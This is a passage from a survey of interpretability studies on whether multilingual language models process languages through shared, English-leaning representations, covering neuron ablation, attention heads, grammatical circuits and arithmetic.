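The direction seems to represent more than the word "not". In 44 cases, a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence using a word with the opposite meaning, such as "unwilling" instead of "not willing". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68 percent of these cases, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want".

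For three of the models, the researchers narrowed the effect to a single feature. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features. In Gemma-3-4B, one feature responds to negation words in all four languages, and changing it alone reversed negation in at least 91 percent of sentences. The feature they selected in Llama-3.1-8B was active less often in Vietnamese, and changing it had less effect on negation in that language.

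Such features may be exceptional. Nguyen and colleagues cite other 2026 work, involving some of the same researchers, which found that most features' effects do not transfer across languages, even when the features are active in several. They also chose the negation features because those features worked well in English.

The study still helps interpret the logit lens results. Schut and colleagues found that function words seldom pass through an English stage, which could suggest that models handle them separately in each language. But negation relies on function words in all four languages, and its representation transfers between them. So the absence of an English word under the logit lens isn't evidence that a representation is not shared across languages.

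The study does not settle whether that representation is anchored to English. Directions from other languages worked too, so the English direction had no special status. But three of the four main settings were translations into English, and the fourth was from English into Vietnamese. The researchers report that changing the target language made little difference.

### Safety training in one language

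Developers train models to avoid harmful or toxic output, and much of the data for this safety tuning is in English. Dumas and colleagues cite several studies that found that safety and instruction tuning in English alone also changes behaviour in other languages. In one, Li and others found that training a model to produce less toxic text generalises across languages. If models handled each language separately, tuning in English should have little effect on the others. Dumas and colleagues suggest that language-neutral concepts would explain the transfer. If a harmful request leads to similar middle-layer states in English and Korean, training that changes the model's reaction to one should also change its reaction to the other.

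Some support for this comes from hidden states. Nguyen and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Wang and others that found a universal refusal direction, which affects whether a model declines a request in any of the languages tested. The carry-over of safety tuning to other languages is less direct evidence, because the tuning changes a model's weights in many places and the improvement could come from several of them.

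The carry-over may also be incomplete. Schut and colleagues warn that models may need safety tuning in each language if their representations are not fully universal. They found that the amount of vulgar vocabulary in the middle layers varied between languages, particularly for languages in which developers had not safety-tuned the model. These words do not necessarily appear in the output, but Schut and colleagues think they could make a model easier to manipulate in those languages.

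## Switching off language-specific neurons: the translate, reason, translate account

Besides patching and steering, which put new information into a hidden state, researchers can switch off parts of a model and check which abilities it loses. Several groups have done this with language-specific neurons, which are active or important for one language but hardly for others. One influential set of results led to a detailed version of the literal-translation account, which is a stronger claim than the semantic hub hypothesis.

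### Two ways to find the neurons

Most of this work concerns the feed-forward parts of a model's layers. Each neuron there computes a single number from the hidden state, its activation. This number determines how much of the neuron's own fixed vector the layer adds to the hidden state:

feed-forward update = sum over all neurons of (activation × the neuron's vector)

Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes its vector from the sum and leaves the others unchanged. Llama-2 70B has 2.29 million of these neurons.

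Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that fire mainly on one or two languages. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model, using seven languages for Llama-2, and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. They then divided a neuron's firing rates by their total, which gives each language a share, and computed the entropy of the shares:

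entropy = −sum over languages of (share × ln share)

Suppose a neuron fires on 40 percent of French tokens but only 2 percent of English and 2 percent of Chinese ones. Dividing each rate by the sum of the three gives shares of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, which have an entropy of about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron with equal rates in all three languages has the highest possible entropy, ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. Tang and colleagues kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy.

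Entropy depends only on the proportions between firing rates, so a neuron with rates of 0.004, 0.0002 and 0.0002 also scores 0.37, even though it hardly ever fires. To exclude such neurons, the method also required a minimum firing rate in at least one language. In Llama-2-70B the minimum was 0.515, so the neuron in this example would be excluded.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, measured a neuron's effect instead of its firing rate. For a given document,

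importance of a neuron = length of (layer output without the neuron − layer output with it)

They selected the neurons whose importance exceeded a threshold on every document in a language. They also define a neuron more broadly, as any row or column of a weight matrix, including the attention matrices. Testing neurons one at a time would take too long, so they computed the importance of all neurons in a matrix at once, using an approximation for some attention matrices.

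The entropy method compares languages with one another, while the importance method examines each language separately. A neuron that matters for text in every language could therefore pass the importance test for French. The two methods also led to different conclusions about English. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in Llama-2-70B, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and suggested that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. Zhao and colleagues concluded from the overlaps between languages that English has an especially large number.

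The entropy method finds language-specific neurons mostly in the early and late layers of Llama-2-70B. The second of its 80 layers has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. The similarity between the model's representations of translated sentences follows the opposite pattern, rising quickly in the early layers and falling toward the end. Tang and colleagues think the early neurons bring languages into a shared space and the late ones turn the result into words.

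This distribution does not hold for every model. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used the entropy method on 21 languages and found that most of the language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with few in the first half. Either newer models need less special processing of the input, or the neurons that do this processing fire for too many languages to have low entropy.

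### Zhao and colleagues' workflow

Zhao and colleagues first decoded the hidden states at each layer into tokens and used a language detector to classify the tokens as English or not. On questions in other languages, the early layers gave mostly non-English tokens, the middle layers mostly English ones, and the last layers mostly non-English ones again. From this they proposed a workflow with three stages:

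1. The early layers understand the question by converting it into English.
2. The middle layers solve the task. Their attention parts reason in English, while their feed-forward parts supply knowledge in several languages.
3. The last layers generate the answer in the original language.

The workflow broadly matches the semantic hub hypothesis. In both accounts the dominant language has a special role, and Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese took the place of English in Chinese Llama, a model with extra Chinese training. But the workflow goes beyond the anchoring claim, because it has the model solve the task in English. It also assigns reasoning and knowledge to two different parts of the layer, a division that is not part of the hub hypothesis.

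To test the workflow, Zhao and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had found. They first had the models summarize news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary. Zeroing about 0.13 percent of all neurons lowered the average score from 26.6 to 0.37 in Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama-2, and from 25.8 to 0.21 in Mistral. Zeroing the same number of random neurons gave scores of 26.7 in Vicuna and 25.7 in Mistral.

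These neurons are clearly important, but the test did not include English, so it doesn't show that they are specific to the other languages. Zhao and colleagues included English in their next tests, in which they zeroed language-specific neurons in one part of the model at a time. They chose tasks to match the stages: questions about a paragraph, mathematics problems, common-sense questions and summaries. The table shows the scores, with the other languages averaged.

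| Task | Neurons zeroed | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph questions | none | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| | early layers | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| | middle layers | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| | last layers | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Mathematics | none | 20.4 | 13.1 | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| | middle layers | 7.2 | 3.4 | 38.2 | 18.4 |
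| | all except middle-layer attention | 19.0 | 7.8 | 46.2 | 18.3 |
| Common sense | none | 57.8 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 37.5 |
| | middle-layer attention | 33.7 | 30.3 | 51.2 | 28.9 |
| | middle-layer feed-forward | 57.5 | 37.5 | 61.2 | 35.1 |
| Summaries | none | 13.1 | 26.6 | 13.5 | 25.8 |
| | last layers | 13.1 | 25.7 | 13.8 | 24.3 |

The results for the early layers fit the first stage well, since English scores hardly change while the other languages lose more than seven points. The evidence for the other stages is weaker. Zeroing the middle-layer feed-forward neurons lowers the other languages' scores on common-sense questions by only 2.0 and 2.4 points, a small effect to support the claim of a separate store of multilingual knowledge. Summaries get only slightly worse without the last-layer neurons. The first test caused a near-total collapse, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference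 to sparing neurons associated with English this time. If so, the collapse came partly from neurons that English uses too.

Zhao and colleagues chose the boundaries between the stages by trying several options on the Chinese paragraph questions and keeping the one that hurt Chinese most and English least, so the Chinese result is not an independent test. In Vicuna, zeroing neurons in the first eight layers lowered the Chinese score from 55.5 to 44.9, while zeroing those in the first six lowered it only to 55.1. The German score also fell, from 50.3 to 40.7, even though German played no part in the choice, so the choice of boundaries does not fully explain the effect.

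### Whether the damage shows reasoning in English

A model that can no longer write French will fail a French summarization task no matter where or how it reasons. Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for Simplified Chinese in Llama-2-70B and asked it in Simplified Chinese to describe standing on the summit of Mount Everest. The answer mixed Traditional Chinese characters with English, but it still described a climber who had reached the top and felt excited. The model still largely understood the question, although it had lost much of its control over the script and language of its answer.

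A better test would let the model answer without writing in the language being tested. Mondal, Sen and colleagues came close to this in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) by using XNLI, where the model only has to choose one of three labels. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on English examples, then zeroed the entropy-selected neurons for the test language. Accuracy fell only from 80.5 to 79.8 percent in Vietnamese, from 75.0 to 74.4 in Hindi and from 70.0 to 68.5 in Urdu. Yet zeroing such neurons made the model considerably worse at predicting text.

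Zeroing did more harm on XQuAD, which tests question answering from a paragraph. The score dropped from 64.1 to 49.9 in Hindi and from 77.5 to 63.2 in Chinese. When Mondal and colleagues selected neurons by how often their activations were unusually high, zeroing them barely affected XQuAD scores. They argue that setting a neuron to zero may not switch it off, since negative activations can also carry information. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a method that compares the full range of activations, and reports up to 4.9 times as much damage to the intended language per neuron.

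Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, found a similar gap between firing and importance in Llama-2-7B. Zeroing the entropy-selected neurons for Vietnamese left accuracy on Vietnamese reading questions at 38.3 percent, slightly above the original 37.2. Zeroing Vietnamese neurons selected by how much they contributed to the model's predictions lowered it to 22.3 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. But this also lowered English accuracy on exam questions, from 45.8 to 35.2 percent, and zeroing the Chinese neurons selected the same way reduced performance in Vietnamese more than in Chinese. The neurons that a task in one language depends on thus seem to contribute to other languages as well.

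The middle-layer results of Zhao and colleagues suggest the same. They identified the neurons from German, Chinese and Spanish text, yet zeroing those neurons lowered Vicuna's score on English paragraph questions by 16.6 points, slightly more than the 15.3-point drop in the other languages. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on English for every language, but the loss would be just as large if all languages, including English, used the same language-neutral neurons. The ablations support the sharing and use claims, but the evidence for English in the workflow comes from decoded tokens, which is the same kind of evidence the logit lens provides.

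Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, concluded instead from similar experiments that the model reasons in a shared semantic space, not in English. They noticed that many neurons fire often for several languages but not for all, and put these in a separate category. In a 7B model fine-tuned for mathematics, neurons for one or several languages were common in the early layers and largely absent from the middle ones, where neurons that fire for all ten languages dominated. They also split the last stage of the workflow into a step that prepares the output language and another that selects the words.

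### What happens to the original language

If the early layers literally converted a question into English, the original language should be hard to detect afterwards, unless the model stored it separately for the answer. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, tested this in Llama-3.2-1B by averaging the hidden states over each sentence and training a simple classifier to identify the sentence's language from among 200. The classifier's F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer.

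They also compared Portuguese, Spanish and French versions of the same sentences from the European Parliament. In the first, eighth and last of the model's 16 layers, the representations of 98 or 99 percent of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language. So the middle layers keep clear information about the input language, even when distinguishing languages as similar as Spanish and Portuguese. At least in this small model, English doesn't completely replace the input, but the model could still use a concept space biased toward English. The result also doesn't show that the model needs the information about the input language to solve a task.

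In fact, the mark may get in the way. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More* (a different Zhao), averaged the hidden states for each of 11 languages and found the directions in which the averages differed. They removed these directions from the middle layers and restored them in later ones:

new state = old state − strength × (part of the old state along the language directions)

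Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose in all ten models tested, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points. When the directions were removed in the upper layers instead, the models were less likely to answer in the language of the question. The gains are modest, but they indicate that reasoning doesn't depend on most of what distinguishes the languages' average representations.

After the removal, the hidden states for other languages in Qwen-2.5-7B moved toward the English ones, and the model answered in English more often as the removal got stronger. We would expect this from a shared space that leans toward English, but a model that reasoned in literal English could show the same result, because its middle layers wouldn't need information specific to French or Thai either.

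*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* examined the step into the shared space more directly. Tezuka and Inoue calculated the centre of the shared space in each layer from the hidden states of English sentences and their translations, then looked for neurons whose vectors move a state closer to that centre. Inside the model, translations are more similar to each other than mismatched sentences are. Zeroing the top 1,000 of these neurons, 0.2 percent of those in Llama-3-8B, sharply reduced that difference. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect on it.

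The model also became worse at factual questions it had previously answered reasonably well. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score dropped by 0.41 in Dutch and 0.49 in Italian, compared with 0.03 and 0.04 when random neurons were switched off. This is good evidence that the model uses the neurons that help align its languages. But these neurons probably also do something else that matters for answering questions in Dutch and Italian. If the damage came only from a failure to reach the shared space, it should be greatest in languages that start far from English. Tezuka and Inoue note that Dutch and Italian states are already close to English ones, yet the score fell by only 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean, from about the same starting level.

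They found a second group of neurons in the late layers, which move states out of the shared space and toward the language of the answer. These were generally more language-specific than the first group, which makes sense if the first group moves every language into the same space and the second has to move states somewhere different for each language. This also suggests that many of the neurons other researchers call language-specific mainly control the output, which would explain why zeroing them damages a model's ability to write text more than its ability to choose a label.

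### Turning languages on and off

If these neurons control the output language, activating them should change it. Llama-2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. Tang and colleagues raised the activations of a language's neurons to their average for that language, and the share of answers in the question's language rose from 40 to 99 percent for Indonesian and from 87 to 99 percent for Chinese. GPT-4's ratings of the content changed little in most languages. When they switched off the Spanish neurons and activated the Chinese ones, the model gave a Chinese answer to a Spanish question about time management.

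Gurgurov and colleagues tried this between all pairs of their 21 languages, with six simple questions such as "How are you today?" They zeroed the neurons for the language of the question and added the average activations for the desired language to the existing ones instead of overwriting them. Llama-3.1-8B answered in the desired language 55.4 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent with overwriting. The method worked better for languages such as Chinese, Japanese and German than for those that probably had less training data.

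Like the patching experiments of Dumas and colleagues, these results show that researchers can change the output language while keeping much of the content. They don't show which language, if any, the content was in before. Greetings are an easy test, because an answer can be appropriate without preserving much detail from the question.

Controlling a model's output language does not necessarily make the model better at tasks in that language. In their main experiments, Mondal and colleagues tried to improve transfer from English by setting the target language's neurons to typical values, such as their average on Wikipedia text. On XNLI, accuracy often fell, and any gains were below one percentage point. Fine-tuning only these neurons on the English task data did not help either, and fine-tuning random neurons worked about as well. Mondal and colleagues think the neurons have several functions,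 so overwriting their activations also erases information the task requires.

Gurgurov and colleagues had somewhat more success by adding to the activations. Translation and question answering improved for many languages, especially when the added activations came from the target language or a related one. Results on XNLI and reading comprehension were mixed. They also did not fine-tune on the tasks, so the two studies differ in more than how they changed the activations.

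Zhao and colleagues had reported better results from fine-tuning, but they trained on text in the target language instead of English task data. With 400 documents per language, Mistral's average score over four tasks rose by about two points in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic and Swahili. Its English score rose from 41.1 to 44.6, although no English documents were used. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence of a clear division of labour between neurons, but tuning neurons that served only Thai or Swahili should not have changed the English score. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also reports large gains on mathematics in Korean after tuning Korean-specific neurons in the early layers on examples of self-correction that switch between languages. In both cases the model could learn something about the language or the task from the training data, which it could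 not do from Mondal and colleagues' changes to the activations.

Gurgurov and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one language after another while Llama-3.1-8B answered 70 English questions. Without its English neurons, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. With the French neurons off as well, these answers shifted mainly to Russian. Switching off more languages that use the Latin alphabet shifted them to Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The model still gave some answers in English throughout, although the entropy method had found fewer neurons for English than for any other language. The method may miss much of what produces English, since a neuron active in English and many other languages does not have low entropy.

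## Which attention heads and circuits languages share

When Zhao and colleagues zeroed neurons in the middle layers, performance fell about as much in English as in the other languages. That suggested that languages share some of the components that process hidden states, as well as the states themselves. Attention heads are a natural place to look for shared components because they move information between positions. Every input passes through every head, so two languages count as sharing a head only if it matters for the result in both. A circuit is a set of heads and neurons that together carry out a task.

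### Translation scores without a term for the pair

In machine translation, an interlingua is an intermediate representation that connects all languages, so no pair needs its own mapping. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues argued that language models translate largely through an interlingua. If so, translation quality should depend on how well the model handles each of the two languages, not on how they are paired.

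They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. Their measure of competence was the model's accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions in each language. They then fitted

BLEU = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × source competence + *b*₂ × target competence

and compared it with a version that also includes the product of the two competences. For Llama-3.1-8B and 18 languages, the simple formula explained 73.9 percent of the variance in BLEU (R² = 0.739), and the product raised this only to 74.1 percent. For Aya-23-8B, both versions explained 51.0 percent. The product was not statistically significant even when the researchers left out English.

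A product of competences is only one kind of pair effect, and could miss a special advantage between, for example, Spanish and Portuguese. To cover such cases, a further analysis gives every language one fixed effect as a source and another as a target, and adds the two for each pair. These sums explained 93 percent of the variance for Llama and 88 percent for Aya, so effects specific to a pair can explain at most the remaining 7 and 12 percent.

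Still, the 93 percent is less impressive than it looks, because much of the variance may reflect the target languages themselves rather than how the model connects them to a source. In Llama, average BLEU varied 9.3 times as much across target languages as across source languages. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, which are harder to match in some languages than in others.

The additive pattern is also consistent with both a neutral space and a literal detour through English. Suppose a model starts from a possible 50 points, loses 5 translating French into English, and loses another 12 translating English into Hindi. French to Hindi then scores 33. If translating German into English loses 4 points, German to Hindi scores 34. Each loss depends on a single language rather than on the pair. Translation into English also fits the pattern, because it needs no second step and so loses no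 further points. Excluding English from the analysis doesn't rule out the detour, since the model could still pass through English between French and Hindi. The result counts against separate machinery for each pair of languages, but not against English as a pivot.

### The heads behind translation

To find out which components a model uses to translate, Brinton and colleagues compared the probability of a correct translation after the matching source sentence with its probability after a different one. They estimated how much each attention head contributed to this difference in all 56 translation directions between eight languages.

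A few heads had much larger effects than the rest. In a typical direction, the strongest head in Llama had more than 100 times the effect of the median head. The most important heads were in layers 13 and 14 of 32, about where Qian and Scherrer's patches changed first the language and then the content of this model's output. Some heads ranked among the top 20 in all 56 directions, and their effects nearly always had the same sign.

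The researchers then replaced the outputs of the ten heads that most favoured correct translations with their averages. BLEU fell about twice as much as it did with ten random heads from the same layers. The model's preference for the right answer to exam questions in a single language also fell more than with random heads, so these heads also affect tasks other than translation.

The effect on grammar was weaker. In Llama, the preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences fell by 0.092 on average, from 8.64, compared with 0.069 for random heads. In Aya, it fell by 0.026, less than the 0.045 for random heads. The heads also mattered much less when the model only had to repeat a sentence in the same language. They seem to be partly specialised for translation, though they contribute to other tasks.

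Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, separated two parts of translation, choosing the output language and preserving the meaning. They gave models prompts with five example translations, then replaced these either with translations into a mixture of languages, which removed the information about the target language, or with unrelated sentences in the right language, which removed the link in meaning. They then restored individual heads to find which ones carried the missing information.

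The two sets of heads hardly overlapped. In Gemma-3-12B, activating about 1 percent of the heads from each set was enough to make the model translate without an instruction, about as well as it did when given one. These results agree with the word-level patching of Dumas and colleagues, in which concept and output language could change independently. But all 20 translation directions were to or from English, so the experiment does not show whether the meaning heads work with English or with a language-neutral representation.

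Languages share only some of the heads used for other tasks. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined retrieval heads, which pick facts out of long texts, in five languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57.6 percent of these heads served all five languages and 13.3 percent served only one. In the smaller Phi-3.5 model, the figures were 41.5 and 25.9 percent. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) found a similar mix of shared and language-specific heads for questions that require combining two facts. Strengthening the shared heads, without any training, corrected up to 51.7 percent of the cases that a model had failed in another language. The model had failed in those cases because it used the shared heads too little, not because it lacked the knowledge.

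### Improving translation with Xhosa text alone

If translation relies on general abilities in each language, just training a model on more Xhosa text should make it better at translating Xhosa. Brinton and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100 million tokens of ordinary text, 80 percent of it in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations. The table shows the BLEU scores.

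| Model | Direction | Before | Ordinary text | Paired sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya-3B | Xhosa to English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| TinyAya-3B | English to Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

For translation into English, fine-tuning on ordinary text gave 99 percent of the gain from paired sentences in Llama and 73 percent in TinyAya. For translation from English, it gave Llama only 38 percent of the gain, but all scores into Xhosa were so low that the differences mean little. Fine-tuning on German or Thai, which Llama already translated well, did not consistently improve translation with either kind of data.

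This is good evidence that the models can connect new knowledge of Xhosa to abilities they already have. It does not show that they could have learned to translate without paired text, because their original training data may have contained plenty of it. It also does not rule out a pivot through English, because a model that converts Xhosa into English would also benefit from understanding Xhosa better.

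### Grammatical number, gender and agreement

Grammar is a harder test for shared machinery, because languages differ in what they mark and how they mark it. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traces how Gemma 2B makes a verb agree with its subject in English and Spanish. In both languages, one attention head in layer 13 writes the subject's number along a single direction, and neurons in later feed-forward layers turn this signal into a singular or plural verb. Adding the English direction to Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the model predict plural verbs, and subtracting it from sentences with plural subjects made the model predict singular verbs.

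Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, extended the search to 23 languages and to concepts such as tense and gender. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, along with classifiers that detect each concept in each language. Up to half of the 32 features that most influenced each classifier were the same across languages. In Llama, removing every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the classifiers' performance to 61 percent, close to chance. Removing only the quarter of these features shared most widely lowered it to 64 percent.

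The autoencoders learned their features from mostly English text, so features specific to Turkish or Hindi had less chance to emerge. This may exaggerate how much the languages share, though the researchers checked that the autoencoders could also reconstruct hidden states from other languages.

They then changed one feature at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other two. But changing the translation required activations well above the normal range, and the output was sometimes nonsense.

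One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a literal English translation of a French sentence would not include it. The feature could still partly represent the difference between "he" and "she", which English makes. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the models represent different languages through shared concepts rather than English words, though these concepts are probably biased toward the way English handles them.

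In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues compared agreement in 29 languages, using six models from five families. Their prompts asked for a present-tense verb form after a given pronoun, such as Spanish "habla" ("speaks") after "él" ("he"). They copied the output of one head at a time from this run into a run with a different pronoun, such as "yo" ("I"), where the correct form is "hablo". For each head they calculated

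recovery = (patched gap − unpatched gap) ÷ (gap in the original run − unpatched gap)

where the gap is the score of "habla" minus the score of "hablo". If the gap is 4 in the original run and −4 in the other, and patching a head raises the −4 to −2, that head recovers a quarter of the difference.

The recovery values for all heads form a map of where a model computes agreement in a language. These maps had an average correlation of 0.59 between languages that conjugate their verbs. Correlations were positive for every pair of pronouns tested but varied widely (standard deviation 0.32). Heads that ranked highly in two languages also attended to similar parts of the prompt in both.

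Correlations can be imperfect even when languages use the same heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted agreement circuits in five models, using sentences with common and rare words. Circuits for different frequency levels overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated samples at the same level. Some mismatch is therefore noise, so the 0.59 is best compared with the correlation between two maps of a single language.

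Gidi and colleagues also included Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs do not change with person. On a broader measure that also works for these languages, their maps had little in common with those of conjugating languages. In all six models, English became more similar to the conjugating languages in the third person singular, where its verbs add an "s". Gidi and colleagues infer that languages share circuitry when they require the same grammatical operation.

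Noise could explain part of this. In Swedish, the verb is "talar" whether the subject is "I" or "he", so changing the pronoun leaves a patch with little to restore. The resulting map could be mostly noise, and noisy maps do not correlate. Maps from the non-conjugating languages were also fairly dissimilar from one another, which fits this explanation.

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence that models add language-specific parts to a shared circuit. In its experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to repeat a verb from one sentence in the next while the time changed from "now" to "yesterday". The verb needs a past-tense ending in English but keeps the same form in Chinese. One head that copies the verb was highly active in both languages, while another that promotes past-tense forms was often active only in English.

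### Sharing that follows similarity between languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* asks which languages share the most. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues studied four models and 15 languages with three constructions: verbs that agree in number, pronouns that agree in gender, and embedded questions such as "I know what she saw". For each language, they trained a direction that controls the construction, then used it to exchange information between two sentences:

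new state = old state + (other state's value − old state's value) × direction

Here, a state's value is its component along the direction. Suppose the direction is (1, 0, 0), the state for "the man" is (−2, 5, 1), and the state for "the men" is (2, 3, 4). Replacing the value for "the man" with the value for "the men" gives (2, 5, 1). Only the entry for grammatical number changes, and the model should now predict "are" instead of "is".

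Directions from one language worked much better in other languages than on unrelated constructions or random target words. They worked best between languages with similar syntax. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) likewise found that, across 57 languages, syntactically similar languages shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

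Such results can be misleading if the measurements are worse for some languages. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), the accuracy of classifiers on other languages fell with syntactic distance (correlation −0.66). But the classifiers were also less accurate on their own language when that language was distant from the rest, and in four of 17 languages they did no better than guessing. This problem is less likely to affect the results of Boguraev and colleagues. Their models handled nearly all the constructions well, and their statistical analysis adjusted for both the language that supplied the direction and the language that received it. Distance still had a clear effect in all three constructions.

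For grammar, transfer between two languages depends partly on how similar they are to each other, an effect missing from the translation scores. If languages were connected only through a single centre, transfer should depend only on how well each language connects to that centre. A common centre could still exist, but similar languages would have to depart from it in similar ways. The translation scores may not show the effect because meaning is more uniform across languages than grammar, or because BLEU is too coarse to detect it.

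The languages that supplied the most useful directions generally also responded best to directions from other languages. Boguraev and colleagues call these languages hubs. In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, they compared two possible causes with how strongly each language acted as a hub.

| Correlation with hub strength | Number agreement | Gender agreement | Embedded questions |
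|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the other languages | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Amount of training data | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The amount of data mattered little for two constructions but correlated strongly with the results for gender agreement. These figures come from only 7 to 13 languages, and most of the study's languages are European. A language that is central in this sample might be marginal in one with more Asian and African languages. mGPT was also designed for 61 languages, so it is a weak test of how a model behaves when English makes up 90 percent of its training data.

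If the pattern holds in English-dominated models, the hypothesis of one hub anchored on English would apply only to how the model represents content. Grammar would have several centres, depending on which languages resemble one another. Italian could then be a better source than English for changing the grammar of a Spanish sentence.

In a mostly European sample where English has the most text, it is hard to tell whether a language becomes the hub because it has the most data or because it is similar to the others. A model trained mainly on Japanese, but also on a dozen European languages, would separate the two explanations. Its hub for pronoun gender should be Japanese if the amount of data determines the hub, and one of the European languages if similarity does.

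## Arithmetic, code, images and sound

Human languages share a lot, including words for the same things and often similar grammar, but a Python program, a photograph or a recording of a duck has much less in common with an English sentence. Wu and colleagues tested whether these inputs also produce hidden states close to those for English text with the same meaning, and whether English words can change what a model does with these inputs.

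Adding the unembedding of an English word such as "red" to a hidden state directly raises that word's score, whatever the state represented before. If the model then answers "red", the answer reflects only this direct increase. The interventions therefore need a success criterion that the direct effect alone could not meet.

### Sums in numerals and in words

Wu and colleagues tested arithmetic with 1,123 additions and multiplications with results below 100, where the second number has one digit. They compared every expression in numerals, such as "5+3", with every expression in words, such as "five plus three". Exact translations had high cosine similarity, which is unsurprising because "5" and "five" have similar vectors from the start. Expressions with the same value and different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", were also more similar than expressions with different values.

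The second result might reflect similar first numbers rather than equal values. If two sums are equal and their second numbers lie between 1 and 9, their first numbers differ by at most eight. For example, 24 can be anything from 15+9 to 23+1. Expressions with different values often begin with numbers much further apart. About half of the equal-value pairs consist of two additions, so some of their similarity may come from their first numbers. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) found that models' similarity judgments depend partly on the numbers' size and partly on shared digits, which would make 23 and 24 similar on both counts. A better test would compare "23+4" with "twenty-four plus three", which has the same value, and with "twenty-four plus five", which does not.

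The evidence for anchoring is weaker. After a prefix such as "8=5+", the logit lens gave "three" and "3" about the same probability until around layer 25, when "3" became more probable. This tie does not satisfy Inequality 2, which requires the English word to be more probable. Models may represent numbers in a separate format. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that six models encode numbers in a pattern of sine waves that changes little from layer to layer, so a probe trained on some layers can read numbers in others. Such a code would make it largely unnecessary to convert numerals into English words.

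Wu and colleagues intervened on Llama's hidden states as it processed prefixes such as "4=1+", which it normally completes with 3. They computed the difference between the hidden states for "two" and "three" in English sentences and added it at the plus sign. They counted a success only if the model wrote 2 and then corrected the sum, giving "4=1+2+1". At the best intervention strength, this worked in over 90 percent of 846 additions.

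The extra "+1" shows that the model kept doing sensible arithmetic, but it is weak evidence that the intervention did more than plant the 2. A language model predicts each token from the text so far, so once that text says "4=1+2", the right continuation is "+1" no matter how the 2 got there. The intervention also came late, at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2, when the numeral was replacing the English word. So the experiment shows that English number words can push a model toward the matching numerals, but it reveals little about the middle layers.

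### Python code

Wu and colleagues could not properly test the sharing claim for code, because few English sentences mean exactly the same thing as a piece of Python. They considered pairing functions with their descriptions, but found that the two often corresponded too loosely to produce similar hidden states. They therefore tested only the anchoring claim for code, using Llama-2 and 974 short programs.

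At 6,923 commas inside Python lists, the middle layers gave the English word "and" a higher probability than the token that came next. In the last layers, the token that came next had the higher probability. A person reading out the list "1, 2, 3" might well say "and" after a comma, but Python does not allow it there. "Or" and "not" scored lower than "and". However, "and" often follows a comma in ordinary English, so the middle layers could reflect this pattern without representing the list as a list.

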